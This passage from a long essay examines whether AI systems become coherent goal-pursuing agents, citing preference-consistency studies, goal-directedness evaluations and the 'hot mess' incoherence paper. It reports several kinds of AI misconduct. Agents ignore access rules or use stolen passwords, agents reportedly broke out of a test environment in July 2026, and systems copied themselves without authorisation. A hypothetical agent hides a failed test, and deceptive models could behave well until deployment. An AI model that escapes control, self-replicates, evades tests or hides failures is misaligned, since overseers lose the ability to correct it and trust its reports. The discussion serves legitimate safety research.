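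An engineer can read the plan and reject it, as long as it's short enough to understand. Drexler would make this easier by splitting the work into smaller tasks, so that no single search covers both the repair and the servers.

In the second kind of search, the system might conclude that more computing power would help it find a better plan, and try to get more. Cohen and Hutter's point about simple models makes this unlikely for a pure predictor, which has never seen its choices affect anything outside the calculation. But a system that ran commands throughout its training has seen many such effects, and a model that left them out would fit the evidence badly.

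### What buyers want

The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will outcompete tools even if people know how to build both. One reason is that tools are slowed by waiting for people. An engineer who spends ten minutes checking each correction can approve 48 in an eight-hour day, however quickly the tool writes them. An agent that makes the corrections itself doesn't have this limit.

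His other reason is that acting makes a system better at finding answers. Choosing what to calculate next, which data to learn from or which experiment to run is a kind of action. An adviser has to guess the cause of the login fault from the customer's report, while an agent can find it by adding a line that records what happens at each step and running the program again.

Drexler thinks competition gives organisations little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. A company can let software repair its login page and still decide for itself which products to sell. He also argues that people can guide and monitor rapid AI research from outside the fastest part of the process.

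Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, doubts that organisations will keep using AI only as a tool. He expects people to check AI decisions carefully at first, then stop after months in which nothing needed correcting. A company whose AI has produced successful adverts from detailed instructions might tell it to run the next campaign, and later give it access to a bank account. Hendrycks calls this story speculative. For routine work, however, the market has already moved towards agents, as Gwern expected, since developers now sell systems that browse the web and run code.

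### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks extends the argument about competition to whole populations of AI systems. He says natural selection can happen without DNA, as long as three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin hold: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three. Companies adapt them to different jobs, reuse old designs and data in new models, and imitate whatever sells.

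In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry says the argument from selection deserves more attention than it gets. He writes that selection demonstrably produces selfish creatures, while the argument from instrumental goals rests on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense. Such behaviour doesn't require a selfish intention. Lions that kill a rival's cubs leave more offspring, but they aren't trying to spread their genes.

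Hendrycks expects selfish systems to spread because constraints limit what an agent can do. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught. Suppose half of all agents that log in to computer systems respect access rules and half quietly ignore them. The second kind finishes more jobs, so the ratio of the second kind to the first grows 20% a year. After ten years, the ratio is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1, and 86% of these agents ignore the rules.

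Now suppose that each year developers find and withdraw a share d of the rule-breakers. Their relative growth becomes

1.2 × (1 − d)

which is below 1 if d is greater than one in six. In that case, the rule-breakers die out. The outcome depends on how well people can detect the behaviour and whether they want to stop it.

*The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich, argues that people will usually be able to do both. It accuses Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions apply to dog breeding as much as to wolves, so AI meeting them doesn't mean it will turn out like a wild animal. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Breeders prevent aggressive dogs from reproducing, and many breeds are gentle as a result. Likewise, people decided what to build after GPT-4, which did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and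 competing with other models.

Boudry and Friederich add that commercial competition can make a technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and security failures that came to light after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They concede that AI can fail in more ways than an aeroplane and that engineers understand it less well, but they don't see why either fact would favour selfish systems. However, AI misconduct can also be harder to notice than a plane crash. A customer may be delighted with an agent that fixed a login page, without knowing that it used a stolen password.

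A clever system might also hide its selfishness from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is nearly circular, because the system would have to be selfish before it had a reason to hide anything. Ofria's digital organisms are a counterexample, because they evolved to get past his tests without having any intentions. Boudry and Friederich argue more convincingly that selection could produce selfish AI this way only if each generation became slightly more selfish without developers noticing and responding. Ofria did notice that his organisms were getting past his tests.

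### Breeders and ecosystems in 2026

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in open environments that nobody controls. Boudry wrote that current AI is nowhere near an ecosystem scenario. Their *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeding can go wrong too. Breeders of complex systems can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters.

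Testing can miss failures that are rare per job but frequent once an agent is widely used. Suppose an agent does something catastrophic once in every 100,000 jobs. A developer who tests it on 10,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe. If customers then give it ten million jobs a day, it will cause about 100 catastrophes daily. Boudry responds that dog breeders long faced the same problem. But breeders could not put the same dog in a million homes within a week, whereas developers can distribute an agent that quickly.

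Boudry and Friederich are largely right about the mechanism, judging by how companies choose models in 2026. Developers decide which models to train, how to test them and which to release. A released model's behaviour affects later models mainly through people's decisions about data, methods and products. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation, but say this isn't yet a result of evolution. Developers have less control over models whose weights anyone can download, because no single developer can decide which versions people modify and share.

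Hendrycks is closer to the truth about what people select for. Buyers want agents that finish long jobs without supervision, and training agents on results can reward them for getting past obstacles. People can also select for traits they didn't intend to, as language models' tendency to flatter users shows.

Boudry and Friederich don't equate "domesticated" with "safe". Some people breed dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. In the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. People had trained and started those agents, so the attack is evidence that a domesticated system can be dangerous. It is weaker evidence that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI has collapsed, though one commenter on Boudry's essay cites it for that.

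A company could also move from breeding to an ecosystem without intending to. Suppose it lets the login agent start copies of itself with edited instructions, and a script gives more computing time to the copies that close the most faults. The copies vary, inherit their instructions and spread at different rates, and no person chooses among them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to use measurable thresholds to assess whether the whole system around a model can evolve in this way. Assessing the model alone could miss the problem, because the script does much of the selection.

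## How closely language models' choices fit a utility function

The login agent works steadily towards one result without needing to rank any other outcomes, whereas an ideal agent ranks all outcomes. The second premise of the limited-danger argument is that learned programs fall well short of this ideal. Researchers have tested this premise on language models by offering them thousands of choices and checking whether the answers fit a single ranking. In these studies, "the model prefers X to Y" means only that it picks X more often when offered both.

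### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues set out the method that many later studies copy or criticise. They describe two states of the world to a model, label them A and B, and tell it to reply with only the letter of the one it prefers. They usually ask each question ten times, then swap the descriptions and ask again, so that a habit of answering "A" isn't mistaken for a preference.

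The simplest check on the answers is to count cycles like the fruit trader's, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles.

Counting cycles ignores how firmly a model prefers one thing to another. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also fit a *Thurstonian model*, which treats the utility of each outcome as a noisy quantity. Outcome x has a mean utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², which measures how much its utility fluctuates from one question to the next. The probability that the language model picks x over y is then

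P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is about 84% and Φ(2) is about 98%.

For example, three outcomes like those in the study are that global poverty falls by 10%, the model receives $500,000, and the model receives a kayak. If their mean utilities are 2, 1 and 0, and each utility has a variance of 0.5, the denominator is always 1. The model then picks less poverty over the money 84% of the time, the money over the kayak 84% of the time, and less poverty over the kayak 98% of the time.

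In practice, researchers start with the observed percentages and search for the means and variances that come closest to reproducing them. If the model had picked the kayak over less poverty 80% of the time, while still preferring less poverty to money and money to the kayak, no means and variances could reproduce those percentages, because the kayak's mean would have to be higher than less poverty's, less poverty's higher than money's, and money's higher than the kayak's.

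To measure preference consistency, researchers fit the utilities to some of a model's choices and count how many of the remaining choices those utilities predict. This answers Shah's objection that any behaviour fits some utility function. The function for his twitching robot gave a separate score to every action in every history, whereas this method gives each outcome only one mean and one variance. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, a model could easily fail the test.

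### What *Utility Engineering* found

Mazeika and colleagues tested language models' preferences among 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a horse to an asteroid striking the Earth. They used 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and measured capability by scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. More capable models had firmer preferences, and a single set of utilities predicted their choices better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

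They then tested whether models value a gamble at its expected utility, which is the property that defines an expected utility maximiser. With the utilities above, a 50% chance of $500,000 and a 50% chance of a kayak has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The researchers also offered gambles like this as options, which gave each gamble its own utility. The gap between that utility and the expected utility shrank as models became more capable, including when the model had to work out the probabilities itself, as with the prospect of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election.

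Another test used free-form questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is a clear tendency, but it falls well short of always choosing the best option.

Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Reassuringly, larger models tended to choose against outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, such as power gained by physical force. They also tended to choose against having their strongest preferences reversed, although Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist such changes.

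The exchange rates sound more extreme than the choices behind them may have been. The researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose a is 0.3 for both countries. Ten American lives have the same utility as one Japanese life if b is about 0.7 higher for Japan (0.3 × ln(10)). With the variances used above, the model would pick one Japanese life over one American life only about 75% of the time. The utility curve flattens so quickly that a moderate preference for one country produces a ratio of ten to one.

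More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this comes from overlap in the models' training data. They also showed that developers can change the utilities. Training a small Llama model on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### Order, wording and forced answers

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities reflect how the questions are asked more than they reflect the model. They translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typing errors, changed the labels and placed the questions within long software logs. GPT-4o and its smaller version still gave much the same rankings.

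The order of the options mattered more. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to pick A and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B, whichever outcome the letter stood for. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when the prompt allows only two answers. As evidence, they show that the fitted utilities predict choices better when the answers are averaged over both orders, so that always picking A counts as an even split between the two outcomes.

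Always picking A could also mean that the model has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Adding a dollar to one option, as in his example of the egg and the album, would help distinguish a gap from indifference. Averaging treats a gap as indifference, so it can make preferences look more complete than they are.

The ranking of countries' lives depends heavily on forcing the model to favor one country over another. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the country comparisons with a scale of answers instead of a choice between two letters. A four-point scale with no neutral answer produced a hierarchy of countries, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found, but a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint produced much more uniform scores.

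This makes it hard to believe that the model holds a strong view about the relative worth of Japanese and American lives. The lean could still be real, because training may have taught the model that it should give the neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny favouring any country when asked directly. But an agent carrying out a task can often decline to choose between two groups of people, and the neutral answer may then be the better guide to its behaviour.

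### Several rankings in one model

Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's inconsistent answers as noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) proposes that a model contains several rankings and that each answer draws on one of them. A committee can vote for A over B, B over C, and C over A even if no member has circular preferences. A language model's choices may be circular for a similar reason, since it learned from millions of authors who disagreed.

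The researchers tested seven open models on four sets of 50 items. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two American cities was larger and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. They judged every pair in both orders and with four wordings.

The researchers tested a rule that noisy choices from one ranking should obey. If a model chooses less poverty over money 84% of the time and money over a kayak 84% of the time, it should choose less poverty over the kayak at least 84% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time. In the clearest example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather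 than the athlete.

The rule assumes that every outcome is equally noisy, whereas the Thurstonian formula gives each outcome its own variance. Suppose the kayak's variance is 10 and the other two variances are 0.1. Less poverty then beats money 99% of the time but beats the kayak only 74% of the time, even though the preferences are not circular. Some of the violations might therefore fit the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used. The preferences among the athlete, the executive and the old woman do not fit it, because no set of variances can produce a circle of majorities.

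The number of rankings a model needed varied widely. For the runaway car, Gemma 4 31B needed only one, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of nearly five and human answers about two and a half. For jokes, Gemma needed about three.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that each ranking may represent a different system of values. That is plausible for the runaway car, but it doesn't explain why it took nearly five rankings to account for one small model's answers about city populations, which don't involve values. That model may have switched between different ways of guessing.

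### Better and worse versions of the same outcome

A ranking of 500 fixed descriptions may not carry over to new ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each. A set about religious freedom, for instance, might range from a government that permits no worship to one that protects worship everywhere. If a model prefers the original version to some unrelated outcome, it should prefer the stronger versions to that outcome too.

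They kept 100 of these seven-step ladders, after using another language model to check that the steps were in a clear order. They compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A ladder passed against an outcome only if the model being tested never chose a stronger step less often than a weaker one.

Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1% when it reasoned before answering. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6% with reasoning and 41.3% without. The models could identify the better version when they saw two side by side, picking the stronger one about 97% of the time. Their choices failed to follow that order only when they compared each version with something else.

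The test is severe because a single dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If mistakes at the six steps were independent, a pass rate of 59.5% would mean each step went the right way about 92% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues accept that models respond to the ladders. In 77.2% of comparisons, the choices rose or fell with the steps too reliably to be chance.

The test can also be too lenient. A model that gives the same answer at every step passes, because its line never falls. The average curve for Opus 4.6 was notably flat, and the model's choices followed the steps reliably in only 58% of comparisons, so part of its high score may come from ignoring the improvements.

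Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models were more consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the full-sized GPT-5.4, both with and without reasoning. Letting the model reason first raised the pass rate by 17 to 33 percentage points in the three GPT-5.4 models, but lowered it from 79.5% to 70.7% in GLM-4.5. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of the time on life and species but only 39% on personal freedom. The researchers suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, which are probably sharper about freedom and religion than about saving species.

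These results are compatible with the low cycle counts in *Utility Engineering*. A horse, a carbon tax and an asteroid strike are easy to rank consistently because they differ so much. A ladder tests whether the ranking stays consistent when the differences are small.

### Choices with consequences

None of the answers so far required the model to give anything up. Economists usually trust what people buy more than what they say they like, and they have a standard test for whether purchases fit a utility function. Suppose a shopper with $12 buys 2 apples and 5 pears when apples cost $1 and pears cost $2. The next day, apples cost $2 and pears cost $1, and the shopper buys 5 apples and 2 pears for $12. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost $9. The shopper therefore chose each basket over the other when the other was cheaper, and no utility function that increases with the amount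 of fruit can explain both purchases.

Mazeika and colleagues cite earlier studies that found language models behaved rationally in such tests, but note that those studies covered only a narrow set of choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a wider set of fifteen choice tests from economics, covering social and environmental preferences as well as money. It fits one utility function across the tests, allowing for some random answers, and compares the result with the preferences the same models reveal in strategic games. This is a more demanding check than asking a single kind of question, because an agent with one utility function should show the same preferences in both settings.

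In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) required 20 models to carry out the task they picked, so each choice committed the model to a little work. In *Social Priors* (2026), which borrows the method, the model sees two tasks, writes A or B on the first line, and then completes the task it chose. *Social Priors* calls the dislike of tedious work the largest preference known from such experiments.

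The models in the original study also favoured leisure and well-written prompts, and preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice. Their preferences became stronger and more coherent as capability increased, which agrees with *Utility Engineering* but not with the ladder tests. Wang and colleagues add that training objectives don't explain many of these preferences, including the one for leisure. But picking the less boring of two tasks takes a single decision, whereas Omohundro's robot works towards outcomes that it ranks highly.

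Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models do that. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, between outcomes such as saving the lives of people of particular nationalities. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, so by the usual measure these models were very consistent.

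The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. In each prompt, the researchers promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in half of the prompts and from the bottom third in the rest. Three other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. The researchers also varied the prompts in other ways to check that the writers could do better or worse work and that the judges would notice.

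| Entry whose wins the judges counted | Entry it competed against | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Promised an outcome the model ranked highly | Promised an outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Urged to perform well | Same prompt without the urging | 76.8% |
| Told that it was "world-class" | Told that it was "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promised funding for a harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% |

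The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference to the models' work. An ideal agent that believed the prompt would have worked harder for them, and the effect of urging shows that the models could have done so. The models may not have believed that the sponsor existed. But harmful causes did worsen their work, even though those sponsors were just as imaginary. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers probably train models to avoid, so this could be a trained reaction to certain topics that has little to do with weighing outcomes.

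Preferences do sometimes affect how models act. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that when a task earned a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive it. So the gap between how models rank outcomes and how hard they work for them doesn't always appear, and where it will appear can't be predicted from a ranking fitted to forced choices.

### How hard models try

A model whose choices fit a utility function doesn't necessarily pursue a goal. It could rank 500 outcomes with perfect consistency and do nothing to bring any of them about. A model could also pursue whatever goal its user sets even if its preferences among jokes were circular, so that it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A.

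Measuring pursuit is tricky, because a system can fail through lack of skill as well as lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by testing a model's skills one at a time. They calculate how well it would do on a larger task if it used those skills fully, then compare that with what it achieves:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of skills − random result)

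One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, so two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model measures well enough that it could average 17.5 cm, but its towers average 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.6. A model that measured less accurately and could average only 16.5 cm would score 1 if its towers reached that average.

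The models measure the blocks' heights with a noisy tool, and they have information that averaging repeated measurements improves accuracy. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by about 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 is off by about 0.2 cm. Models took many measurements when estimating a height was the whole task, but every model took fewer when it was the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before building its towers.

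Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, scoring very highly even on a task in which a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and Wikipedia passages interrupted them. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task. Most also kept roughly that order in how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of what its skills allowed.

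These scores cover only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may also have trained models to keep their answers short and finish quickly, so a model that takes too few measurements might be pursuing another goal. They tested models from early 2025 and earlier, and left out models that reason at length before answering because those models often made up the results of their own actions. Developers have since worked harder on training agents to finish long jobs. That training rewards what this test measures, so newer models may well score higher.

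### Inside an agent on a grid

A system can fail because it isn't trying or because it is mistaken about its surroundings, and its results alone don't always show which. To tell the two apart, Arghal, Chen and colleagues compared an agent's moves with what they could read from its activations (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). The agent was GPT-OSS-20B, the same open model whose choices about whom to sacrifice went in a circle. It saw a text map of walls and open squares and had to reach a goal square one step at a time.

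The agent chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on 7 × 7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15 × 15 grids. Rotating or reflecting the map, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The agent therefore seems to have been responding to the position of the goal rather than favouring one direction, unlike the CoinRun program, which always ran right.

The agent also managed a simple instrumental goal, fetching the key every time a locked door blocked the way. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and the useless key lay on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. The program trained on Keys and Chests made a similar mistake, because collecting keys had helped it earn rewards for opening chests. Arghal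 and colleagues suspect that the language model agent had learned that keys help in games, and that its instructions didn't fully override this.

They then trained probes to reconstruct the map from the agent's activations. The probes identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal less than two squares from their true positions on average. The reconstructed maps were blurry, especially about walls.

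The researchers worked out the best moves on each blurry map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the blurry map. They conclude that many of the agent's errors came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so some mistakes would match the blurry map by luck.

Other probes tested for plans by predicting the agent's moves. After the agent had reasoned, they predicted its next move correctly 66.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before it reasoned, they predicted all five of its next moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Reasoning made the next move easier to decode but made the map and the later moves harder.

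When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations to change the represented position of the agent or the goal, the agent's behaviour changed only if they intervened in every layer at once. This is much weaker causal evidence than that from the Sokoban network, where marking a few squares redirected the player. The probes show that the agent's activations contain information about the goal and the route, but it's still unclear how the agent uses it.

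### Which parts of the ideal agent fit

Language models' choices fit a utility function best in how they rank outcomes. When large models choose between short descriptions of very different outcomes, a single utility function predicts most of their answers. It predicts them less well when the outcomes differ only slightly, when the subject is controversial, or when the model is allowed to answer that it has no preference. The evidence on gambles comes mainly from hypothetical questions put to models from 2025 or earlier.

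Language models' fit to a utility function is weakest in the link between how they rank outcomes and how they act. Omohundro's robot derives all its actions from its utility function, while the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested made no extra effort for outcomes they had consistently chosen. Models pursue a goal much more reliably when the prompt sets it, but the best evidence for this comes from tasks with block towers and small grids.

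This evidence supports the second premise as a description of current models. It is less reassuring about danger, because an agent can be harmful without having consistent preferences about kayaks, jokes and carbon taxes. The robot's argument for protecting its plug involves only two outcomes, finishing its work and being stopped first. A model could rank those two consistently even if it contradicted itself about nearly everything else.

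## Whether failures on long tasks are consistent or random

An AI system that prefers finishing its task to being shut down must act on that preference consistently over many steps to prevent a shutdown. Sohl-Dickstein's hot mess hypothesis predicts that more intelligent systems will act less consistently, so their failures will look like unrelated accidents. If the hypothesis is wrong, the failures of advanced AI could all push toward the same outcome.

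### Eleven people's rankings

In Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. Volunteers chose the 60 entities, then five people sorted them by intelligence and six others sorted them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis, and nobody did both sorts, so the raters couldn't produce the result by applying a theory of how the two qualities are related.

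The pattern held separately among living things, organisations and AI models. Raters also considered AI models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that evolution may explain this gap, since extra intelligence persists in a species only if the animals use it to improve their fitness.

The rankings are evidence of how these entities look to a few scientists, which may differ from how they behave. Sohl-Dickstein points out that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that people can't interpret. The question's mention of a fixed utility function could also have made complex entities look less coherent. A commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that mentioning one favours things with simple goals, which is why a thermostat seems more coherent than Google. But a company with fifty projects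 may be pursuing all of them competently.

Even if systems do become less coherent as they become more intelligent, they could still become more effective. Sohl-Dickstein describes effectiveness as roughly a system's total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A simple system that applies 80% of its 10 units of capability coherently has an effectiveness of 8, while a more intelligent system that applies only 30% of its 100 units coherently has an effectiveness of 30. He says researchers should run experiments to find out whether the gain in capability or the loss of coherence has the larger effect. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* calls his arguments reasonable but too weak to support his conclusions.

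### Measuring scatter

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Sohl-Dickstein and four colleagues ran the same model on the same question many times and split its error into squared bias and variance. They then calculated its error incoherence, the share of that error due to variance.

Programming tasks show how this works. Automatic tests check the code a model writes, and each test gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose a model fails a particular test in a fraction p of its runs. Its average result is 1 − p, which is p short of the target, so its squared bias is p². The variance around that average is p(1 − p). The two parts add up to p, so

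error incoherence = p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p

Error incoherence is 0 for a test that the model fails every time and 0.9 for one that it fails in a tenth of runs. For a whole set of tasks, the researchers divided the total variance by the total error, so the result is lower when failures recur on the same tests than when they are spread thinly over many.

Statisticians usually apply this split to many models trained on different data. Here, the model stayed the same, and the variance came from randomness in how it chose its words. On the multiple-choice questions, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt, with three runs for each of ten sets of examples. They collected at least 30 runs per question because their overall estimates stabilized at about that number.

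The models, which date from mid-2025, were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion weights. They answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA), fixed bugs in real software, and answered questions about topics such as their own survival. On the multiple-choice exams, the researchers let the Anthropic and OpenAI models assign probabilities to the options, so a model could express doubt without changing its answer from run to run.

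### Longer reasoning, more scattered errors

On every kind of task, error incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. On the science questions, the relationship between reasoning length and incoherence was almost the same for Qwen3 models of all sizes, although the larger ones got more answers right. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers on almost every run. They chose this example because its variance was among the highest, but the switching is hard to reconcile with a settled wish to stay on.

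Models reason for longer on harder questions, where they make more mistakes of every kind, so a commenter on the critique calls the result trivially obvious. For example, a model might always fail five of 100 quick pass-or-fail tasks because it lacks some piece of knowledge, and have a 1% chance of slipping up on each of the others. Its error incoherence would be about 16%. If the tasks were long, and it still always failed five but had a 20% chance of slipping up on each of the others, its error incoherence would be about 63%, only because there are more chances to slip up on a long task.

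The opposite result was still possible, because a longer task also gives a model with the wrong goal more steps in which to pursue it, and such a model would tend to fail in the same way each time. The researchers didn't find this pattern in the tasks they chose.

To hold difficulty constant, they also compared runs on the same question. Runs with longer reasoning than usual for that question had much higher error incoherence than the shorter runs, although the two groups were about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* proposes an explanation unrelated to the models: a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one could support any of them. The experiment can't rule this out for multiple-choice questions. It fits the software repairs less well, because they showed the same pattern without a list of answers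 to choose from.

Length alone doesn't seem to make errors inconsistent. When the researchers let models reason for longer, accuracy improved and error incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that this lets models go back and correct their mistakes.

### What happens as models grow

The results are mixed on Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis, which concerns intelligence. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though the second trend is noisy. Larger models made fewer errors in both groups. Bias fell at about the same rate on easy and hard questions, but variance fell more slowly on hard ones, so it made up more of the remaining error there.

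The paper's summary says larger models are more incoherent in several settings. The critique calls this selective, because in most experiments coherence improved with size or stayed the same. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, error incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest.

One of the researchers replied that two of the three settings show a robust link between intelligence and incoherent errors. Those two are the 2023 survey and a toy experiment with tiny networks. The third setting, which uses real language models, gave mixed results, so the critics' reading is closer to the evidence that matters most. The revised blog post on *The Hot Mess of AI* describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent.

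### A network that imitates an optimiser

The toy experiment tested whether a network learns the right target before it learns to reach that target reliably. The researchers wrote an optimiser that walks towards the lowest point of a long, narrow, four-dimensional valley in steps of equal length. They recorded 20,000 walks, each 4,096 steps long. They then trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million weights to predict each step, written as a string of digits, much as a language model predicts words. They placed each trained network at 4,096 starting points and let it take 2,048 steps by itself.

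The larger networks finished with less error, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently over a long series of actions. If large language models learn in the same order, the most capable ones will mostly have the right objective and fail by pursuing it inconsistently.

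This is a lot to infer from the experiment. The networks always picked the most probable digit, so a network that started twice from the same point would follow the same path both times. Variance here therefore measures how much the errors differed between starting points, while in the other experiments it measures how much repeated attempts at the same task differed.

All the training walks also led towards the same place, so the networks had no other target to learn. As the critique points out, a small network that ended up in the wrong place was unable to do better, which is different from being inclined to go somewhere else. A test of wrong goals would need training data that fit two targets equally well, as in CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels and the program's mistake was highly consistent.

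### A larger share of a smaller error

The main objection to error incoherence is that it can rise while a model gets better in every respect. Suppose an improved model replaces an earlier one:

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 20% |
| Later | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 90% |

Total error has fallen tenfold and random error by more than half, yet the later model looks far more incoherent because random error makes up a larger share of what remains. On a single pass-or-fail test, error incoherence equals one minus the failure rate, so any improvement raises it.

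The researchers don't dispute the arithmetic, and say they are interested in what kind of errors remain rather than how many. One of them argued in the discussion that a model with tiny bias and somewhat larger variance is still much better to face, because if it pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, it wouldn't stick to that goal over time, and its copies wouldn't all share it.

The part about copies follows from the measurements, but the part about time is less certain. Error incoherence compares separate runs, so it doesn't show whether the mistakes within one run are connected. Suppose that in one run out of ten, a programming agent decides to hide a failed test and spends the next six hours covering it up. The measure counts much of this as variance because the runs differ, even though the agent in that one run pursued a goal very consistently.

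A commenter in the same discussion thinks an arrangement like this would be unstable, because a system that picked its goal at random would be liable to pick a different one as soon as it lost track of what it had been doing. This is plausible for a model with a poor memory, but an agent that keeps notes in a file can reread its goal there.

The same commenter gives the best argument for taking the measure seriously. If training tends to produce skilled systems with wrong goals, their errors should be consistent, because a skilled system can reliably pursue the goal it has. If training produces systems that mostly understand the intended goal but get confused, their errors have no reason to be consistent. Inconsistent errors are therefore evidence against the first possibility, though the commenter considers them extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

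A dangerous model that behaved well until its release would give the intended answers throughout testing, so there would be no errors to count. The researcher who defended the paper says a deceptive model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true after the model starts acting on its plan, but the measure can't detect it earlier.

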